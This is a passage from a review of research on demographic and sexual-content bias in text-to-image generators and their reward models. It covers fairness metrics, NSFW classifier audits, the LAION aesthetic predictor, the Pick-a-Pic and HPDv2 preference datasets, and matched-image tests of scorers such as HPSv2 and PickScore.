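Simpson's index is the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group. Some authors report 1 minus this value, so that a higher number means more diversity. The squared distance from equal shares is Simpson's index minus 1/K, where K is the number of groups, so the two measures always rank generators in the same order and do not count as separate evidence. A common measure for gender is the men-minus-women score, which is the share of men minus the share of women. It is 0.6 for an 80/20 split and −0.6 for a 20/80 split. Averaging this score can hide a bias because positive and negative values cancel. For example, if 80% of the doctors a generator draws are men and 80% of the nurses are women, its average score across the two jobs is zero.

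The measures in the table are unsigned and don't depend on which group has which share. Suppose a base model draws 40% White, 30% Black, 20% Asian and 10% Latino people, and the tuned model draws 40% White, 10% Black, 20% Asian and 30% Latino people. Both models have a distance of 0.224, an entropy of 1.28 and a Simpson's index of 0.30, even though the share of Black people fell by two-thirds. Because these measures can miss such a change, a study of drift has to report the shares themselves.

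Measuring race and gender separately can also hide the loss of a group. If half the images showed White women and half showed Black men, both attributes would be balanced, but no Black women would appear. Wei's team found a gap of this kind in generated faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, a quarter of what the team would expect from an unbiased generator.

### Compared with what?

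A group's share of the images can be called biased only relative to a reference distribution, and researchers disagree about which to use. Equal shares are simple, need no outside data, and fit the view that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour any group. But they depend on how the researcher divides people into groups, so splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian would change every group's target.

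A target based on population or labour statistics suits users who want a realistic picture of a profession. The user must choose a population, since the demographics of doctors in one country differ from those of doctors worldwide, and the target will reflect existing inequalities. Nizam and Davis illustrate their system with a target for "doctor" of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A generator that matched this target exactly would be 0.37 from equal shares, where the maximum distance is 0.866. They decline to name a correct target. Their system lets the user declare one and reports how far the images depart from it. Others can then challenge the choice, but the system does not prevent a user from choosing a bad target.

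Comparing a tuned model with its base model isolates the effect of fine-tuning, even though there is no reason to assume the base model's own shares are fair. Suppose women make up 30% of the workforce in some occupation, 20% of the people the base model draws, and 35% of those the tuned model draws. Tuning has raised the share of women by 15 points, bringing it 15 points closer to equal shares and moving it from 10 points below the labour statistic to 5 points above. Only the comparison with the base model shows how much tuning changed the share. Roos's team make a similar point about training data, noting that a gap between a generator's images and real-world statistics doesn't show whether the generator amplified the bias in its data or merely copied it.

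### Sexual and other harmful images

Researchers usually measure harm with an NSFW classifier. Abdel Magid's team use one from the company Freepik that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high, and they count everything except neutral as NSFW. A rise in their NSFW rate can therefore consist largely of mildly suggestive pictures. They also calculate a skin-exposure ratio, which is the area of bare body skin divided by the total area of body skin, face, clothes and hair. This ratio can detect changes too small to alter the classifier's label, but it cannot distinguish a swimmer from a sexualised office worker. Neither measure covers violence or hate.

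Researchers check both kinds of measurement against human judgement. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with the unsafe category including violent, hateful, disturbing and political content. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker agreed with the final human labels on 59.0% of the images, a second research classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. Leng and colleagues also found that a generator can look safe because it fails to draw what the prompt asks for. On 50 convoluted prompts from the message board 4chan, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled or merely displayed text, and the Moderation API rated nearly all of these images safe. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's measured harm on a test of harmful prompts merely by making it follow prompts better, so researchers need to count failed images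 separately.

Comparing women with men is also difficult because several classifiers are more likely to flag women. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that three common classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in scenes of daily life. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reports a similar tendency in tools that rate how suggestive a photograph is. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype* (2023) describes how Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists behind that investigation, tested a Microsoft tool on himself. He scored 22% for "raciness" when bare-chested and 97% when he put on a bra, which covered more of his skin. The comparison is well controlled but involves only one person.

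The closest thing to a large test at equal exposure is *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024), which ran three classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes and treated every flag as an error. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male nudes, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at nearly the same rate, 35.0% and 35.7%. Pose and style could explain part of the gap, since artists may paint women in more suggestive poses. The evidence therefore suggests that many classifiers, but not all, are biased against women. Both 2024 audits predate the Freepik model. Human ratings do not always show the same pattern either. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), the images that participants rated as significantly more NSFW included pictures of men generated from both positive and negative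 prompts.

Subtracting the base model's rate doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. Suppose tuning raises the share of revealing pictures from 10% to 30% for both sexes, and the classifier flags 60% of the revealing pictures of women but only 30% of those of men. The measured rate rises by 12 points for women and 6 for men, so tuning seems to affect women twice as much. Dividing the rate after tuning by the rate before would give the right answer, because the measured rate triples for both sexes. If the classifier instead flags an extra 5% of all pictures of women regardless of content, only subtraction gives the right answer. Researchers need human labels for pictures of both sexes to know which kind of error the classifier makes.

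### When the judge shares the reward's preferences

A generator's score from the reward model it was trained on shows only that the training worked. Using a different scorer helps less than it seems to if both have the same bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds a bias towards attractive faces among the reward models used to tune and evaluate generators. A generator that learned to draw more attractive people could therefore rise on several leaderboards without following prompts any better.

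The same circularity can affect demographic labels. Abdel Magid's team use a version of CLIP to label the people in the generated images, and the rewards they optimise include CLIP itself and the CLIP-based PickScore and HPSv2. Optimising an image for one of these rewards may alter details that CLIP associates with a group but that a viewer would hardly notice, so the label could change even though the person looks the same to the viewer. The labels may still be correct, and the concern is weaker for ImageReward, which has a different backbone. Labels from FairFace or from people would settle the question because neither was used in the optimisation.

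### Settings that change the mix without training

The sampler carries out the denoising steps, and its settings can alter demographic shares while the generator's weights stay the same. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. Under the exact solution for KL-penalised training, a reward gap of 1.4β against women would produce a shift of the same size. The HPSv2 score levelled off early while the share of men continued to rise, so a developer monitoring image quality would have had no reason to notice the shift.

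The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each step, had a similar effect in small models that Roos's team trained on coloured digits and on faces. Stronger guidance produced more images that matched the stereotype in the training data, and weak guidance could make such images less common than in that data. The team did not test guidance on Stable Diffusion.

Fine-tuning studies can have this problem because developers often change the sampler along with the weights. Flow-GRPO, for instance, uses fewer steps during training than afterwards. If a researcher runs the base model at 40 steps and the tuned model at 10, part of any difference in who appears may come from the step count. Filtering can also distort the comparison. Roos's team discarded portraits without exactly one clear face, and Wei's team replaced images in which the software found no face. If tuning changes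 how often one group's faces pass such a filter, that group's measured share changes too. Researchers can help readers rule out these explanations by running both models with the same settings and reporting how many images the filter removed from each.

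## What audits of preference data and aesthetic ratings found

Reward models can learn any preference reflected in the ratings and comparisons they are trained on, but few researchers have examined that data directly. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues name only two earlier studies of text-to-image reward models or their datasets.

### Which images the LAION aesthetic predictor rates highly

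LAION used its aesthetic predictor to pick about 1.2 billion images with English captions, all scoring at least 4.5 out of 10, from its web collection, LAION-5B. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on these images. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, score 6.5 or more, and developers often fine-tune generators on this top set.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, searched the captions for words that describe identity. For each word they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which here amounts to:

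PMI = log( word's share of captions in the top set / word's share of all captions )

A PMI of zero means that a word is as common in the top set as in the whole collection. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity words and appeared in 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of the top set. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common in the top set than in the whole collection, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common.

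Some of these results rest on very few images. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, but "white" appeared in 9,617 captions in the top set and "Latino" in 26. A count of 26 has a margin of error of about ±10, so Latino people are probably under-represented, but it is hard to say by how much. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. The count for "white" is unreliable for a different reason, which is that the search pattern also matches captions about white dresses and white walls. Taylor's team add that captions may not mention that a person is White.

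The predictor doesn't use captions, so the result for "woman" must come from something in the images, possibly the women themselves or the way people photograph them. Much of the top set comes from sites where photographers and artists show their work, such as 500px and DeviantArt, and 25 sites supply 52% of it, compared with 36% of the whole collection. If those sites carry more captioned pictures of women than of men, "woman" would have a high PMI even if the predictor ignored gender. The threshold is also extreme, so a group whose scores vary more could be over-represented even if its average is no higher.

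Taylor's team also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
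| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Of the 177 images, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the images. Taylor and colleagues read the scores as a preference for Western and Japanese art, though they grant that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of this. It seems to explain a good deal, because in the table European sculpture has almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of any department.

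The WikiArt collection avoids most of this problem because it consists mainly of Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Among its 81,444 works, the predictor favoured realistic scenes. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or more, but only one of 762 Picassos did. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 4.9% of portraits (693 of 14,112) and 0.16% of nude paintings (3 of 1,923). This is some evidence that it does not reward nudity as such, although it may treat photographs differently.

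### Whose ratings trained the predictor

Taylor's team reconstructed the predictor's history from blog posts, code repositories and an unlisted YouTube video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann. Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of ratings.

| Ratings | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Users of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
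| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings in the Simulacra dataset. Its creators assumed that most volunteers lived in the United States and Europe but did not survey them. Contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, while the Simulacra volunteers rated each image on its own, so the two sets of ratings measure different things. Schuhmann included each dataset once because that suited his "subjective taste", and chose the network's design by looking at the results.

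Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor reproduces a "male gaze", in which pictures of women exist to please male viewers. The high PMI for "woman" and the fact that one man made the design choices both fit that reading. But the gender of most of the raters is unknown, and this evidence doesn't establish what caused the high PMI. A stronger test would be to retrain the predictor on other people's ratings and check whether the PMI for "woman" falls.

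### Who made the choices in the preference datasets

For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and required a Gmail or Discord account. By the time they wrote their paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 rankings, an average of about 150 each. The paper does not break the users down by age, gender or country.

Annotators for HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, ranked groups of images by quality and prompt match. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, quality took precedence. An annotator who followed that rule would rank a polished image of the wrong subject above a clumsy image of the right one.

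HPDv2 and ImageReward both take their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of requests that Discord users gave to Stable Diffusion. The paid annotators could therefore only choose among pictures generated from these users' prompts. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) describes the users as probably young and tech-savvy.

### Which people annotators preferred

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced social bias from the choices in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, through the reward models trained on them, to video generators tuned with those reward models. At each stage, they used 42 everyday verbs, such as "bake", "fish" and "read", that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group.

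For HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, Cai's team used GPT-4o-mini to extract the verb and any mention of gender or ethnicity from each caption, and three vision-language models to label the people in the images. The team kept only comparisons that involved one of the 42 verbs. This left 28,783 comparisons in HPDv2, covering 29 verbs, and 14,958 in Pick-a-Pic, covering 19, which is less than 5% of either dataset. The image labels are more reliable for gender than for ethnicity. In a check on 400 generated videos, the three models' combined labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

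Cai and colleagues measured gender preference using pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. HPDv2 annotators preferred men for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable pairs (69%), while Pick-a-Pic users preferred women for 11 of 18 (61%).

These counts are small. If each verb were equally likely to favor men or women, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The Pick-a-Pic result alone is therefore weak evidence that users preferred women. Counting verbs also ignores how many comparisons each verb had and how strong the preference was. The total number of times men and women won would be a better guide.

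White people were the most preferred ethnic group in both datasets, at 43.3% in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic. East Asian and Indian people came next. Preferences differed for some verbs, and annotators favoured Black people for "bake" and East Asian people for "fish".

### Choice or supply

A group can appear often among the preferred images either because people like those images or because the generators produced many of them. This ambiguity mostly doesn't affect the gender figures, because each pair included both a man and a woman.

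Comparing two images made from the same prompt does not fully separate a preference for images of women from a preference for one generator's images, because the two images could come from different generators. Kirstain and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If Dreamlike also drew women more often for the same prompts, images of women would win more comparisons even if users cared only about image quality. HPDv2 mixes images from even more generators. Repeating the count using only pairs from a single generator would rule out this explanation.

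The ethnicity figures are much harder to interpret, because the share of preferred images that show White people has to be compared with the share among rejected images. If the preferred share were 43%, a rejected share of 43% would mean the annotators had no overall preference, 30% would mean they favoured images of White people, and 55% would mean they favoured images of everyone else.

White people are probably overrepresented in both datasets at least partly because of the generators that made the images. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's default person was already a light-skinned Western man, and both datasets contain images from versions of that generator. Some prompts also name an ethnicity, so the figures partly reflect what users requested. The imbalance does not show that annotators prefer White people,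 but it still matters for training because a reward model trained on fewer examples of other groups may score pictures of them less accurately.

### Sexual and illegal images in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep sexual material out of Pick-a-Pic but only partly succeeded. They blocked prompts containing listed phrases, monitored activity logs and banned users who generated such images. Before training PickScore, they filtered the prompts again and removed the banned users' data.

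In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the images themselves using Concept2Concept, a method that runs an object detector over a set of images and counts which concepts appear together. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons from the training data and kept the image the user preferred from each comparison, or one of the two at random if there was a tie. They found pornography, child sexual abuse material, and sexualised images of women, girls and children, though men and boys were also affected.

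Some prompts in the dataset asked for such material outright, but a phrase list cannot catch prompts that produced it without asking for it. For example, "Japanese redhead woman" produced a picture of a naked person, and "An asian woman" produced a sexualised picture.

Generators were already producing sexualized pictures of women without reward fine-tuning. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* used an automatic classifier to give Stable Diffusion's pictures "sexy" scores. The average score was 0.11 for women from the UK and 0.63 for Latin American women. The averages for women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru were between 0.6 and 0.8.

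The design of the web application may have made the problem worse. Users could skip a pair only by changing the prompt. If both images were sexual, the dataset would record a sexual image as preferred whichever one the user picked. Concept2Concept kept only the preferred images, so its samples show that the dataset contains this material but not whether users chose it over something else.

The team sent the identifiers of the flagged rows to the dataset's creators, who promptly took Pick-a-Pic offline. Removing the dataset did not affect PickScore, which Kirstain's team had already trained and released, or copies that other researchers had downloaded. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note that the larger second version of Pick-a-Pic contains sexual prompts. They still trained on it to compare their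 method with earlier ones, but kept its prompts out of their user studies.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) records that LAION released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the detected material.

### Why content in the data may not reach the reward model

A reward model trained on comparisons learns from the differences between the two images in each pair. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 comparisons and finds that 100 of the preferred images are sexual. The table gives two ways this could happen.

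| Type of comparison | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both images sexual | 80 | 60 |
| Sexual image beat a non-sexual one | 20 | 40 |
| Non-sexual image beat a sexual one | 20 | 10 |

In case A, sexual images won half of the comparisons that could reveal a preference, so these comparisons would not train the model to score them higher. In case B, they won 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that learned this preference would score sexual images about 1.4 points higher. Fine-tuning with β = 1 would then roughly quadruple the odds of generating a sexual image. An audit of only the preferred images would count 100 sexual images in both cases.

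A reward model's preferences also depend on how it was trained. Kirstain's team gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared, so one user's hundreds of comparisons on a single sexual prompt would influence PickScore less than if all comparisons counted equally. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the model it started as. PickScore and HPSv2.0 were both fine-tuned from CLIP, and Cai and colleagues found that PickScore's slight preference for women is only a little stronger than CLIP's.

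A similar caution applies to pre-training data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes Stanford Internet Observatory researchers, who thought that the illegal images in LAION-5B probably influenced the models trained on them. They thought the influence was not necessarily drastic, because a generator can combine sexual content and children after learning about each separately.

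The dataset of comparisons used to train HPSv2.1 has not been released, so outsiders cannot audit it and can only give the model images and study its scores.

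## How reward models score matched images of different people

Researchers can test a reward model by comparing its scores for images of people who differ in race or gender but are otherwise as alike as possible. Two studies that did this found that gender affects the scores, but their results on race conflict. A third study suggests that tests with synthetic images may not reliably predict how reward models score photographs.

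Abdel Magid and colleagues presented their study at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. They scored existing sets of synthetic images in which similar scenes appear with people of different races and genders. Cai and colleagues made new images with FLUX and named the person's ethnicity and gender in the prompt. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the lightness of the skin within a single image. (This is Mingyang Xu, not the Xu who led the ImageReward study.)

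| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Three synthetic datasets | 100 FLUX images per prompt | 210 photographs and 54 synthetic faces, each in seven versions |
| What differs | Race and gender of the person | Ethnicity and gender named in the FLUX prompt | Lightness of the skin |
| Prompt for scoring | Occupations and adjectives | Everyday activities | "a photo" |
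| Scorers | CLIP, HPS, ImageReward, PickScore, VQAScore | CLIP, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1, PickScore | LAION predictor, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore |

### Gender and occupation

Abdel Magid's team used three datasets. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, SocialCounterfactuals adds occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and environments. The team scored these images with four sets of prompts, mostly in the form "A photo of a friendly person" or "A photo of a nurse". The first set covers warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the Stereotype Content Model in psychology. The second follows the ABC model, whose dimensions are agency (roughly, power and status), beliefs (from "modern" to "traditional") and communion (such as friendliness or sincerity). The third contains descriptors from DALL-Eval, an earlier bias test, such as "exotic" and "thug",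 and the fourth contains occupations.

For each scorer, dataset and prompt, the team fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Abdel Magid and colleagues first rescaled each scorer's results within each dataset to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. β₂ is the average score for women minus the average for men, and β₃ measures how that gap differs between racial groups. They treated a coefficient as significant if p was below 0.05, a threshold that one test in twenty would pass by chance if race and gender had no effect. The paper and its supplement plot the coefficients without printing their values, so the results show which prompts produced the largest gaps, but not exactly how large those gaps were.

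On CausalFace, occupations made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps and 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender, averaged over the scorers. This may partly reflect the length of the occupation list, since a longer list would fill more of the top 30 by chance. The direction of the gaps tracked US employment statistics, with men scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men and women for jobs held mostly by women. Nurse, receptionist and handyman were among the prompts with the largest gaps. The exceptions all favored men, who also scored higher for many jobs in which most workers are women.

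A reward with this pattern would tend to exaggerate the base model's existing stereotypes. If the base model draws mostly male pilots and mostly female nurses, fine-tuning would make the share of men among the pilots and women among the nurses even higher.

The occupational gaps were smaller on SocialCounterfactuals. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and backgrounds partly suppress the effect of the person's demographics. A scorer can match the word "nurse" to a uniform and a hospital ward, but a cropped face leaves it little besides the person's appearance to compare. Generators usually draw the uniform and the ward, so SocialCounterfactuals is probably a better guide to the gaps during fine-tuning.

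In their supplement, Abdel Magid and colleagues report large gender gaps on that dataset for words suggesting weakness or threat, such as "meek", "dominated" and "terrorist", and for sexualised words such as "seductive". Racial gaps were also large for prompts about political and religious beliefs. Occupational stereotypes therefore cannot explain all the differences.

Cai and colleagues tested everyday activities instead. For each combination of 42 verbs and seven ethnic groups, they used FLUX to generate 100 images of men and 100 of women, 58,800 in total. A typical prompt described someone baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. Three annotators checked 100 images sampled from the benchmark, and at least two confirmed the intended attributes in 97. The team scored the images against a prompt that named the ethnicity but not the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies", so neither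 gender matched the text better. They standardised the scores, averaged them over each set of 100 images, and subtracted the women's average from the men's.

| Scorer | Men minus women, average | Lowest among the seven groups | Highest among the seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | −0.13 (East Asian) | +0.03 (White) |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.48 (East Asian) | +0.73 (Black) |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.30 (East Asian) | +0.03 (Black) |
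| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.35 (Latino) | +0.15 (Indian) |

HPSv2.0 scored images of men higher than images of women in every ethnic group. If scores for both genders are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.60 means a random image of a man outscores a random image of a woman 66% of the time. In the earlier example of best-of-four selection, a slightly smaller gap of half a standard deviation reduced a group's share from 20% to 12.6%.

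The other averages are much smaller. HPSv2.1 and PickScore score images of women higher on average, but neither average differs significantly from CLIP's (p = 0.62 and p = 0.41). PickScore's average also combines opposite results, since it scored women higher among Latino people and men higher among Indian people.

FLUX may have generated men and women differently in other respects. If it showed women in softer light, for example, a scorer that rates soft light highly would appear to favour women. But all four scorers rated the same images, so the images alone cannot explain why HPSv2.0's average is 0.68 higher than CLIP's. HPSv2.0 must have learned to give higher scores to something in the images of men. This could be men themselves, or a feature that FLUX generates more often with them.

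The two versions of HPSv2 gave such different results that a study has to specify which one it used. Abdel Magid and colleagues refer only to "HPS". They found that it ranked White men above White women, which fits Cai's result for HPSv2.0 (a gap of +0.61 among White people) better than the result for HPSv2.1 (−0.08).

### Opposite rankings by race

To compare racial groups, Abdel Magid's team ranked the images in each matched set from highest score to lowest, then averaged the ranks over genders and sets. HPS and ImageReward both ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, for negative prompts such as "dishonest" as well as positive ones. Both models therefore seem to score images of White people higher regardless of the prompt, since a model that only associated White people with good qualities would rank them lower for negative prompts. This fits the team's separate finding that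 optimising single images for these two rewards often made the people look White.

VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. Since VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, this suggests it associates negative descriptions more strongly with Black people. A generator tuned on VQAScore could therefore draw more White people for "a trustworthy person" and more Black people for "a dishonest person". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. The patterns for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore were weaker than those for HPS and ImageReward.

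Cai and colleagues got a different order with their FLUX images. They removed the ethnicity from the scoring prompt, leaving, for example, "A person is baking cookies", and averaged the standardised scores for each of the seven groups. For each verb, they turned the averages into shares with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each group's average by the sum of the exponentials for all groups. Equal scores would give each group 14.3%. The table shows the shares averaged over the 42 verbs. These shares describe the scores and don't predict how often a tuned generator would draw each group.

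| Scorer | Highest share | Lowest share | White share | White position among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.1% (White) | 11.3% (Indian) | 16.1% | 1st |
| HPSv2.0 | 17.4% (Middle Eastern) | 10.1% (White) | 10.1% | 7th |
| HPSv2.1 | 18.1% (Latino) | 11.1% (Black) | 12.4% | 6th |
| PickScore | 17.4% (East Asian) | 10.4% (Indian) | 15.0% | 4th |

These differences look small partly because of the softmax. The logarithm of the ratio between two shares is approximately the difference between their scores. For HPSv2.0, the shares of 17.4% and 10.1% correspond to a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations between Middle Eastern and White people, almost as large as the scorer's gender gap. Gaps of this size barely change Simpson's diversity index, which the team also report. It is between 0.847 and 0.850 for all four scorers, and its maximum is 0.857.

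The two studies disagree about HPS. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it scored White people highest, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored them lowest and HPSv2.1 second lowest. Differences between versions of HPSv2 cannot fully explain this, because neither version favoured White people in the second study. The results for Asian people also conflict. HPS ranked them last in the first study, but in the second, East Asian people came fourth of seven under HPSv2.0 and third under HPSv2.1.

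Differences between the images are a more likely explanation. Adding "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" to a FLUX prompt may change the clothes, colours and setting as well as the person, and HPS could be scoring those changes. The datasets in the first study have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that images in the same set can differ in earrings, facial hair or minor background details. If one generator consistently drew a group with more attractive lighting or fewer defects, averaging over thousands of its images would not remove the difference.

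The two studies also use different prompts. Scoring a portrait against "a photo of an honest person" requires a different judgement from scoring a kitchen scene against a long description of baking. Few users would request the first, and Abdel Magid's team note that some of their prompts may lie outside the reward models' usual training data. They found consistent racial rankings across their own prompts, but those prompts don't include the other study's detailed activity scenes.

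Average ranks and average scores can also put groups in different orders. Suppose a reward model scores the image of a White person 0.1 higher than the image of a Black person in nine matched sets, but 2 points lower in the tenth. The images of White people have the better average rank, but the images of Black people have an average score 0.11 higher. Such extreme sets would have to be common to reverse the whole order, so this is less likely to explain the conflict than the images or prompts.

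Running both studies' images through the same version of HPS, with both kinds of prompt, would help explain why their results differ. If White people scored highest in one set of images whatever the prompt, the images would be the cause. ImageReward also needs a second test, because Cai's team did not include it and the evidence that it scores White people higher comes only from the first study.

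### Lightening and darkening one face

Xu compared altered versions of the same image so that differences between people would not affect the comparison. The set included 210 real photographs of faces from the FairFace dataset and 54 synthetic images from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, one for each combination of six skin types, three scenes and three random seeds. A program found the skin in each image and changed its lightness, L*, by −15 to 15 units in steps of 5. It blended the edges and left the rest of the image unchanged. For skin with L* = 58 and b* = 18, the largest changes would move the individual typology angle from 24° to 52° or −21°.

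Every version of a face has the same pose, hair and expression, so subtracting the original's score removes the effect of those features. On the photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave the unaltered image close to the highest score, and scores fell as the skin was made lighter or darker, forming an inverted U on a graph. If a scorer were biased toward lighter skin, its scores would instead rise steadily from the darkest version to the lightest.

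Xu summarises the curves with two numbers, a fidelity index and an asymmetry. The fidelity index measures the penalty for lightening or darkening the image. On the photographs it was 0.074 for the LAION predictor and 0.088 for PickScore. The asymmetry compares the lightened versions with the darkened ones, and a negative value means the darker versions scored higher. Xu also simulated best-of-four selection and measured how much the selected images differed in skin tone from randomly chosen ones. In the table, an asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

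| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, photographs | Shift from selection, synthetic | Shift from selection, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On the synthetic faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin, and selecting images by those scores shifted skin tone by 26.1°, about one type on the Fitzpatrick scale. On the photographs, it scored lighter skin higher, but the difference was much smaller and selection had no significant effect. PickScore gave higher scores to darker images in both sets, though the difference was smaller on photographs. Xu concludes that testing a scorer only on synthetic images can give a wrong estimate of both the size and the direction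 of its bias.

Selecting the images that HPSv2 scored highest shifted skin tone 14.3° towards darker skin among synthetic images and 4.3° towards lighter skin among photographs. Xu agrees that these shifts are not negligible, but calls HPSv2's response to lightness negligible because its fidelity index is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. That comparison appears to use raw scores, which would make it misleading because the LAION predictor's 1-to-10 scale is much wider than HPSv2's. Selection results provide a fairer comparison because they depend only on which image scores highest.

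It is unclear why the results differ between synthetic faces and photographs. Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL changes lighting and composition when it draws different skin tones. But the test compares each image with altered versions of itself, which all have the same composition. SDXL may instead have drawn skin that was too bright or glossy, so that darkening it made the image look better. Framing and lighting may also contribute, because the synthetic images show three scenes, while the photographs are faces from many sources.

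The synthetic result may matter more for reward fine-tuning than the result on photographs, because the LAION predictor scores only generated images during training. A preference that appears only on SDXL's images could still change the skin tones that SDXL generates. It might not affect another generator, and 54 images from one model are too few to show how common such preferences are.

### A penalty for altered images

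An inverted U could arise because a scorer is sensitive to skin or because it penalises any alteration. To find out which, Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin in the 210 photographs. The penalty was about as large as before, so it doesn't depend on skin. For the LAION predictor, it was 0.81 times the penalty for altering skin (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19), and for PickScore it was 1.22 times (0.91 to 1.62).

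Both alterations also create a mismatch between the person and the background, which could itself lower the score. Changing the lightness of the whole image would test this. Xu did not do that, but did rotate all the colours and blur the whole image. The LAION predictor penalised both, and its penalty for blur was about six times its penalty for altered skin. PickScore penalised the colour change but rewarded strong blur. ImageReward penalised blur and rewarded the colour change, and HPSv2 penalised none of the four alterations. A general preference for unaltered images therefore describes the LAION predictor well and PickScore less well, but it doesn't describe ImageReward or HPSv2.

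Xu sees support for this interpretation in an audit by Taylor and colleagues, who concluded that the LAION predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". The two findings are compatible but different, because a scorer could penalise a badly edited painting without preferring photographs to paintings. The label "photorealism" also only loosely describes the museum scores, where European paintings had a higher median than photographs.

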